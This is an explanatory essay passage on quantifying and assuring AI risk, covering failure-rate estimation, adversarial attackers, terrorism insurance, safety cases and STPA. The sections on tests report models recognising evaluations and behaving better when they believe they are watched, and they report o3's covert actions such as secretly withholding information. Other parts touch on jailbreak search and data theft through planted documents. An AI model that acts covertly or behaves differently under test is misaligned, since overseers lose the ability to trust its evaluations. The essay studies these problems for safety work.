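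They then tested whether estimates for some wordings could predict the risk from others. Using 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests, they forecast the chance that at least one of a given number of unseen requests would exceed a chosen level of risk. The forecasts agreed well with results from the remaining 70%. But they divided the requests at random, so nearly every original request would have had rewordings in both groups. The result shows the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but is weaker evidence about requests on new subjects.

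### Using the estimates for a real chatbot

An estimate can be very rough and still be useful. Suppose a developer estimates that a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10 million queries, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 50 either way. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the model would give that answer between 5 and 12,500 times a day. Even at the low end of that range it would happen daily, so the developer should fix the problem before release. Showing that a model is safe enough is harder. If the limit is one dangerous answer in 9 billion queries and the estimate is one in 100 billion, the same uncertainty means the true rate could be as high as one in 2 billion, well over the limit.

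Nobody has checked these methods at anything like the scale of a popular chatbot. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of the worst query on deployments of at most 90,000 queries, which ChatGPT handled in about three seconds in mid-2025. To cover a single day of ChatGPT's queries, the extrapolated line would have to stay straight over several more powers of ten, and the mix of queries would have to stay the same. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers would change that mix.

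The estimated failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any answer that fails to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. Over billions of queries, a small difference in failure rate between definitions becomes a large difference in the expected number of failures.

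Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which most leading companies keep secret. An outside tester can use it on an open model such as Llama, but would need a company's cooperation to use it on a closed one. Partly for this reason, most published results come from small open models or older ones, and the failure rates of today's leading models may be very different.

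Importance sampling is harder to use on long tasks because the correction for each answer is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is randomly about 10% above or below 1, the product will typically be off by a factor of 2.6 after 100 tokens, 20 after 1,000 and 14,000 after 10,000. A few samples with very large corrections would then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this effect by keeping the altered model close to the original, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. An AI agent can write tens of thousands of tokens in one task, and its later steps depend on how websites, programs and people respond to the earlier ones.

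Agents also make importance sampling riskier. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. A chatbot's harmful answer in a laboratory is only text, but an altered agent with access to real email or bank accounts could do real damage, so developers would have to test it in a simulation. The estimate would then depend on how closely the simulation resembled the real world.

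## Intent: when failures are chosen and not random

When engineers do the calculations for beams, tanks and reactors, they assume that the causes of failure are not chosen to exploit weaknesses in the design. They can measure how often strong winds blow, build accordingly, and expect the wind to keep blowing as before. But a burglar, terrorist or hacker may study the design and act on what they find.

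An attacker who looks for a rare fault can also make it common. Cells in a memory chip occasionally flip from 0 to 1 by accident, and engineers can estimate how often. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses certain cells until their neighbours flip, which attackers can use to extract cryptographic keys. Engineers can't predict how often this will happen from the rate of accidental flips.

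### Searching for a rare flaw

Suppose one phrasing in a million gets a dangerous request past a chatbot's safety training. Someone who tries 10,000 phrasings at random has a 1% chance of finding one that works, and a hundred such people who share their results have a 63% chance between them.

Attackers can also find failures much faster than random search would. A lock with six dials has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can solve the dials one at a time in at most 60 tries. An attacker who can tell a near miss from a complete failure has a similar advantage. A failure rate measured over a fixed set of queries doesn't account for this advantage. A developer defending against attackers needs to know how much time, skill and money it takes to find a flaw.

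### Why attack probabilities can mislead

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied methods developed for nuclear reactors to terrorism. A common formula was:

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × damage if it succeeds

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the defender's experts often can't estimate the chance of an attack, because it depends on what the attacker knows, which may include the estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The attacker then chooses the third because of the ranking, which makes the ranking wrong. A different attacker might trust the experts and choose the top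 one, so even a random ranking would correctly predict the attack.

Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can strike one of two ports. Both sides know that an attack on port A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on port B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an unprotected port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either port.

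An attacker with no further information will choose B, so the defender should protect B. But if the attacker can first find out whether an attack on B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't, the best defence is to protect both ports. The table gives the expected deaths, including for an attacker who can research both ports and chooses A if both attacks would work.

| Defence | No research | Research on B | Research on both |
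|---|---|---|---|
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case, which they call a robust decision. Here that means protecting both ports lightly, because expected deaths then never exceed 144,000.

When the attacker can research both ports, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, because the attacker calls off hopeless attacks. But every attack that goes ahead now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. This contradicts their claim that the defender's risk is lowest in this case.

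Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox give invented figures for two types of attack, made by elite and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with type B, but type A looks more dangerous in the totals because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who knows only the totals would therefore strengthen the defences against type A. If that pushes attackers towards type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. An AI company could make the same mistake with its records of misuse. If skilled attackers happen to favour one technique, it will look the most dangerous, even if another would work better for every attacker.

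### The case for estimating them anyway

Brown and Cox were criticising *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt but think attack probabilities are still useful. They would estimate the probabilities under present defences and again whenever the defences change. They would show officials both sets of estimates, because it is very hard to tell whether terrorists have noticed a change.

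They also warn that describing a threat's likelihood in words can cause serious misunderstandings. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind it, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department had taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

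Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins objected in a letter to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic is right, and the port example proves that the standard method can recommend the wrong defence, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

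Other analysts combine the two approaches. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies event trees, game theory and several mixed methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. An analyst can treat terrorists' choices as uncertain events or as decisions. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios and Rios Insua) explores a framework for decisions that involve both intelligent opponents and uncertain outcomes.

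In the port example, a defender could estimate the chance that the attacker can research port B. If that chance is 50%, the expected deaths are 120,000 with heavy protection at B and 132,000 with light protection at both ports. Protecting both lightly becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds 62.5%. The defender still uses probabilities, but they now describe what the attacker might know, which determines the attacker's choice.

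### How insurers price terrorism

The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and no insurer had modelled a loss like it. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter soon published a study of how game theory could help. The study contrasted terrorism with natural disasters such as storms, which "will not change course after you build a seawall" (Insurance Journal, 2002). Later that year, the modelling company RMS announced a terrorism model that used game theory. Gordon Woo, one of its developers, called the usual approach to natural catastrophes "simply not up to the challenge" (Insurance Journal, 2002).

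The models that insurers now use have much in common with that usual approach. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, describe the three main ones. Each has a list of possible targets, from about 7,000 in the RMS model to about 1.3 million in Sunstone, which belongs to Guy Carpenter, Mitchell's employer. Each model assigns a yearly rate of attack to each combination of target and weapon, calculates the damage to insured property nearby, and multiplies the two. If a truck bomb at a particular station has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and would cost the insurer $50 million, it adds $5,000 to the insurer's expected annual loss.

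The rates come from past attacks and expert opinion. Sunstone gives an attack a weight of 65% if it happened in the last five years, 25% if it happened five to ten years ago, and much less if it is older. Experts can then move each rate up or down by as much as 20%. Because Sunstone's records contain only attacks that took place, a country whose police stop nine plots out of ten can look the same as one with a tenth as many plots. If the police then became less effective, the model would show the danger only after more attacks had succeeded.

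Mitchell and Silke suggest that insurers accept such models partly because there have been few large losses since 2001. Insurers also limit how much they can lose. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), they can refuse particular risks and, where state law allows, exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks.

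The federal government covers much of what remains. Once the industry's losses from terrorism in a year pass $200 million, an insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, up to a limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the rest, or $400 million in total. Terrorism insurance therefore depends more on capping what any one insurer can lose than on predicting attacks.

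### Pricing an AI disaster that hasn't happened

Insurers have even less information about AI risks. EconoFact explains that they lack reliable data on large AI-related losses, and cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government adapt one part of the terrorism programme to AI catastrophes. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and the whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

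The insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, but not the chance that it will. This avoids Brown and Cox's main objection, and the estimate can still help with decisions. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. A $50 million-a-year safeguard against a disaster of that size pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 4,800. Officials may be able to agree on whether the true reduction is above or below that threshold without agreeing on its exact size.

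Writing scenarios also helps analysts find failures that fault trees miss. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that catastrophic AI risk is hard to estimate mainly because analysts can't list the possible catastrophes, and so have nothing to assign probabilities to. They blame this partly on a habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and could set off others, so its losses would be much harder to estimate than those of a plane crash in Virginia. They also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. That is doubtful in the exercise's present form, because an insurer who estimates only the loss will put a large figure on a far-fetched scenario as readily as on a likely one. Somebody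 else has to judge which scenarios are credible.

### A model that behaves differently in tests

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed this, because the cars would have passed them all.

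Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. An AI model might come to behave similarly without anyone intending it. MIRI's reliability engineer points to tests that give a model an opportunity to deceive its developers. Training the model to pass such tests may make it more honest, but it may also make it better at deception, which could hide a failure that developers were previously able to see.

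The danger depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model would misbehave only in real use. Let *c* be the chance that such a model would pass every test, and assume that a well-behaved model always passes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model is a bad one after it has passed:

P(bad, given clean tests) = 0.01 × *c* / (0.01 × *c* + 0.99)

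If the bad model recognises every test, *c* is 1 and the probability that the model is bad stays at 1%, however many tests the developer runs. If it fails to recognise one test in 1,000 and misbehaves on those tests, its chance of passing 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing them all would then lower the probability that the model is bad to about 0.05%.

| Tests the bad model fails to recognise | After 3,000 clean tests | After 3 million clean tests |
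|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| One in a million | 0.997% | 0.05% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.74% | Practically 0 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.05% | Practically 0 |

The developer doesn't know which row applies. Suppose a bad model is equally likely to recognise every test or all but one in 1,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that the model is bad is about 0.53%, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 0.5%. At that point, the developer would learn more from a few tests that the model can't recognise than from millions of tests that it might recognise.

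### How often models recognise tests

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human baseline was 92%.

The problem has since affected the testing of leading models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, describes how the outside testers Apollo Research tried to test it for misaligned behaviour. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported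 more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. A good test score is weaker evidence when the model is more likely to have recognised the test.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so researchers also need to know whether recognition changes its behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

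The size of the distortion depends on the share of tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 out of 1,000 situations it takes to be real and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the measured rate will be 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in real use.

One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI has taken past conversations with users, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. This works best for ordinary conversations and is harder with an agent, because testers have to simulate the websites, files and people that respond to its actions. Past conversations also contain few of the rare situations in which a model could do the most damage.

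Researchers can also suppress the internal activity they associate with a model recognising tests. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The method depends on having found the right activity, and suppressing it may affect other things the model does. Still, good behaviour both with and without the suppression is better evidence than passing ordinary tests alone.

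### Evidence that models fail incoherently

A model that hides bad behaviour from testers would need to be fairly consistent, because it would have to distinguish tests from real use, misbehave only in the latter, and make few slips. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) presents evidence that the errors of capable models are often inconsistent. It builds on a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested that more intelligent entities tend to behave less as though they had a single goal.

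The study gives a model the same task many times and splits its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In the study, "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and a model always answers B. All of its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is zero. Another model answers A half the time and B, C and D a sixth of the time each. With a standard squared-error score, its squared bias is 1/3 and its variance is 2/3, so its error-incoherence is 67%. Taking the most common answer from many tries would nearly always give A for the second model, but never for the first.

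The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned, the more of its error came from variance. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were often as inconsistent as smaller models' errors, or more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a simple optimisation procedure, and variance came to make up most of the error as the networks grew.

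*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that failures dominated by variance will resemble industrial accidents, while those dominated by bias will look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If most serious AI failures are accidental, failure rates, backups and repeated testing become much more useful. Voting would also help, though not with actions an agent can't undo, such as sending money to a stranger.

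This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but there are several objections to extending it to catastrophes. One is that error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. If a small model has an error of 1.0, of which 0.3 is variance, and a large model has an error of 0.2, of which 0.12 is variance, error-incoherence rises from 30% to 60%. Yet the large model is more reliable in both respects, with less than half the variance and a squared bias of 0.08 instead of 0.7.

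The measure is also an average, so common errors dominate it. Suppose a model makes unpredictable mistakes on one task in ten and consistently pursues a harmful aim on one task in a million. Nearly all of its measured error would be variance. The study's method would barely detect the harmful behaviour, and would miss it entirely if it occurred only outside tests.

A further objection is that a model can be unpredictable about whether it does something harmful and still be competent once it starts. A person who commits fraud on a whim may carry it out carefully. Long-term plots are less likely if a model's aims vary between attempts, but an agent that can do great damage in a single task doesn't need to have the same aim the next day.

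### Which harms count as random

Developers can reasonably treat a harm as random when nobody benefits from causing it and the model makes the same mistake in tests as in use. Examples include a chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose and an agent that deletes the wrong file. A failure rate measured on realistic queries is informative about these harms, even if the errors cluster around certain subjects.

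Weapon instructions, fraud and data theft through planted documents count as attacks, because people look for ways to cause them. The same flaw can cause accidents and also be exploited in an attack. If an assistant sometimes sends a confidential file to the wrong address, its error rate describes the danger from careless employees, but not from a thief who has learned what triggers the error. To protect against the thief, the company needs to estimate how much effort the theft would take and limit how much the assistant can send.

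The dispute is over whether harmful actions that a capable agent might take on its own initiative are accidental or strategic. Accidental actions should vary from one run to the next and be about as common whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested, while strategic ones should become rarer when it thinks it is. In experiments with o3, harmful actions did become rarer, which is evidence that they aren't purely random. But this doesn't prove that the model had a hidden aim, because training could also have taught it to be more careful whenever a situation looks like a test.

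Until researchers can tell whether an agent's failure was chosen or accidental, safeguards that assume the least about the cause have an advantage. A spending cap works whether an agent misread a price or meant to overspend, as long as the agent can't change the cap.

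## Trust: what justifies believing that a risk is small

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished relying on something from trusting someone. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his daily habits as a clock. Baier wrote that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying only on his routine. In her account, trust means relying on another person's good will, which makes betrayal possible.

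Trust also gives the other person discretion. Parents expect a babysitter to handle things they haven't foreseen, but only within limits. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting, to use Baier's example, is untrustworthy even if the intention is kind.

People can rely on a bridge but can't trust it as they would a person, because it has neither good will nor discretion. They can treat a language model that sorts email in much the same way, by measuring how often it makes mistakes. An AI agent that runs a company's purchasing is more like a babysitter. The company needs to know what the agent will do in situations nobody has tested, and with a human employee it would partly judge that by character. Nobody has a dependable way to measure a model's character, so confidence in such an agent has to come from engineering evidence and from trust in the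 people who vouch for it.

### What lets people rely on a bridge

People have several good reasons to believe that a bridge will hold:

- The designers know what it has to do, such as carry a stated load without swaying more than a stated amount.
- They understand the physics well enough to predict its behaviour under loads that nobody has tried.
- Measurements on the finished bridge match those predictions.
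- Many similar bridges have stood for decades.
- Inspectors check it, and they answer for their mistakes.

A test provides much stronger evidence when its result matches a prediction than when the system simply passes. Suppose engineers predict that a 40-tonne lorry will make a bridge sag by 12 millimetres, and it sags by 20. The bridge is still standing, but the engineers now know their calculations are wrong, so they can't rely on the same calculations to predict how the bridge will behave in a storm.

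Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, emphasises comparing test results with theory in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). His former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which had to work inside the sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't try it there first, but they could test it for heat, radiation and vibration, and check the measurements against their theory of how it worked. The component worked the first time it was used there. Passing 99.9% of tests doesn't justify comparable confidence in a language model, because nobody has a theory detailed enough to have predicted which tests it would fail.

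### Would ordinary engineering practice be enough?

Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2021 Achiam wrote that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted "safety best practices that are common in other professional engineering fields". He said that people worried about extinction had rejected those practices, and called this one of the dumbest mistakes smart people had ever made. In 2022 he urged the field to write a proper specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages on how an AI system should behave in each area of use and how much error would be acceptable.

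Byrnes thinks this can't work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of a highly capable person. Suppose someone wants an AGI to earn $250 billion as Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative company. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do in situations its owners had never imagined, so they could not specify the right behaviour in advance.

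Developers can safely test an AGI only where it can't do much damage, but they need to know how it will behave once it can. Unless they deeply understand why it behaves well in tests, they have little reason to expect it to keep behaving well after such a large distribution shift.

Byrnes nevertheless considers established engineering practices the bare minimum, because they are the only way to have a chance of making something work the first time in a new situation. He suspects the specification would have to describe an AGI's motives instead of its actions, which would make it a specification of trustworthiness in roughly Baier's sense. He doesn't know how to write one, and he doubts that AI companies have the skill, time or desire to do the work.

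One reader of his essay pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for how chatbots should handle things like medical advice and requests for bioweapons, and that these specifications grow as models improve. Achiam's proposal therefore describes today's chatbots fairly well, but he and Byrnes disagree about whether the same approach would work for systems with far more discretion.

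Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, take a position between the two. They have worked on critical software for decades, and they divide the traditional process into eight steps:

1. Describe the system's surroundings.
2. State what the system must do.
3. List the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
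7. Verify that the finished system meets its specification and safety requirements.
8. Assemble the argument that all this is enough.

The first five steps are difficult for the developer of a general-purpose model, who doesn't know where people will use it. The sixth and seventh are difficult because nobody understands in detail how a trained network works. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave the first five to the developers of particular applications and surround the model with simpler programs that check its behaviour. They object to companies fixing safety problems only by adjusting the model, a practice they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

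### Specifying only what must not happen

Byrnes argues that, for an AGI running a company, a list of things it must never do, such as break the law, can't replace a full specification. If the AGI obeys the letter of the list, it will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, one rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Either way, nobody knows how to make it obey reliably.

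Safety engineers can work out what must not happen more systematically by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson developed it partly because fault trees focus on parts that fail, while many accidents happen when every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to switch off the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to also give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't include this. The software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

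STPA has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses that people want to avoid, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss in the worst surroundings, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, in this case that aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. An air traffic controller, for example, instructs pilots and watches their positions on radar.
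3. They look at each control action and ask when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon.
4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen. The controller might have a faulty radar picture, for instance. They also ask why a correct instruction might not take effect, such as a pilot mishearing it.

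For the Mars lander, analysts would ask in the third step what happens if the software switches off the engines too early, and in the fourth what could make it do so. According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found every cause that older methods found in comparisons, and many more. They are promoting their own method, but it addresses a real weakness of fault trees, which give any overlooked cause a probability of zero. STPA produces a list of requirements for engineers, not a probability, so it can't show whether a system meets a numerical limit.

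*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the colleague.

They started from what people value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value prompt news, so another loss is a delay in telling them about a change. From these losses they derived two rules that a program could check:

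- Details of an event are private to anyone not attending it, and no email may contain information that is private to its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each person attending.

A separate program would inspect each action before the agent carried it out. It would block some actions, require others, allow safe ones, and ask the user about doubtful cases. Doshi and colleagues tested these rules in a mathematical model of the system. The analysis quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none with them in any sequence of actions up to a set length. The agent could still move meetings and notify people.

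This partly answers Byrnes's objection about loopholes, because the agent doesn't interpret the rules. But the guarantee depends on correct labels. If the calendar marks the medical appointment as public, the program will let the details through. The rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious company could ban all emails after the agent has read the calendar. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so this ban would also stop the emails that the second rule requires.

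Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a narrow job because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. A program can check whether an email contains data labelled private, but not whether a business plan is legal. *RL-STPA* (2026) also notes that engineers have to reinterpret the steps of STPA when the controller is a trained neural network, because those steps assume that someone designed the parts. Other researchers are applying STPA to the danger of people losing control of AI altogether. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes STPA as promising for this purpose because a loss can occur even when every part of a control loop works properly.

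### Starting with narrow tasks, or improving gradually

Another reader suggested first making AI highly reliable at small tasks, such as succeeding 99.99% of the time at one kind of step. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour, which could be 99.99% reliable there and useless at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but notes that people still find ways to make them misbehave.

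The suggestion is more useful than his comparison implies, because many companies want AI for work that resembles the indoor track. A hospital that uses a model only to sort appointment requests can test it on such requests. But a long task can fail often even if each step is reliable. If a task has 10,000 steps, each with an independent 99.99% chance of success, and any failure spoils the task, an agent will complete it only 37% of the time.

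A third answer to Byrnes is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can fix problems as they appear. He replies with an analogy to the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe.

Gradual testing works in some fields. Test pilots fly a new aircraft a little faster each time while engineers measure how quickly vibrations in the wings die away. If the vibrations last longer at each higher speed, the wings may soon shake apart, and the engineers can stop the tests in time. This works because they understand what causes the danger and know which measurement gives a warning. If AI developers had such a measurement, gradual progress would be much more reassuring. Without one, they depend on the first serious failure being small enough to recover from.

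### How doubts add up in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people making the case divide its main claim into smaller claims, and keep dividing until evidence such as a test or a calculation can support each one directly. They also look for reasons each step might be wrong, and must either answer each doubt or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

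Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to show both how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. For example, the argument in a safety case might give an assessor 95% confidence that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about AI-assisted hacking, the claim that a developer would take its AI offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and shut the AI down within another day. With illustrative confidence levels of 48%, 81% and 56% for these steps, the chance that all three hold is 22%. This small part of the case rests on seven separate judgements, and raising overall confidence to 95% would require about 99.3%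 confidence in each.

Multiplying is right here because each step depends on the one before it. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying for every safety case, because claims can support a conclusion in different ways. The table uses their example of three claims with confidence levels of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Overall confidence |
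|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and the doubts never overlap | 100% − (10% + 15% + 20%) | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | The average | 85% |
| Each covers all of the risk, but their support overlaps completely | The highest | 90% |
| Each covers all of the risk, and the doubts are independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 99.7% |

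The highest figure depends on independence, which is as hard to establish for arguments as for backup equipment. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, overall confidence is 99.5%. They then suppose that the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough, and multiply by that 90% as well, which gives 89.5%.

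Overall confidence is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the formula gives neither method any credit if the two turn out to be too similar. If similarity only makes the second method redundant, overall confidence should never fall below 95%. An AI developer who uses the same language model to judge two sets of tests should be wary of counting the two sets as separate arguments.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

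A calculated probability of disaster applies only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the overall probability as:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer argues that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and an assessor is 99% confident in the argument. The possibility that the argument is right contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk. The possibility that it is wrong contributes 1% of whatever the chance of disaster would be in that case.

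| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

Suppose a developer claims that the risk of disaster is one in a million. If the argument for that claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong argument would mean a 50% chance of disaster, the overall risk is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times what the developer claims. Making the calculation more precise would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

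A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake in an extremely low risk estimate is more likely to have made the risk look too low than too high, because almost any other value would be higher. If an assessor had a second, independent argument and were 99% confident in it too, the chance that both are flawed would be 1 in 10,000, and the overall risk in the worst row would fall to about 1 in 20,000. A safeguard that independently stopped 999 out of 1,000 disasters would reduce the risk further, to about 1 in 200,000, even without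 the second argument.

The formula doesn't make every new technology look dangerous, because a flawed safety argument doesn't always mean a dangerous system. An ordinary bridge will probably stand even if its engineer made a mistake in the design, as many others have. A new kind of AI agent has no such record, so its developer would need other evidence that a flaw in its safety argument would be survivable.

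### Who is making the claim?

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which killed all seven people on board. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

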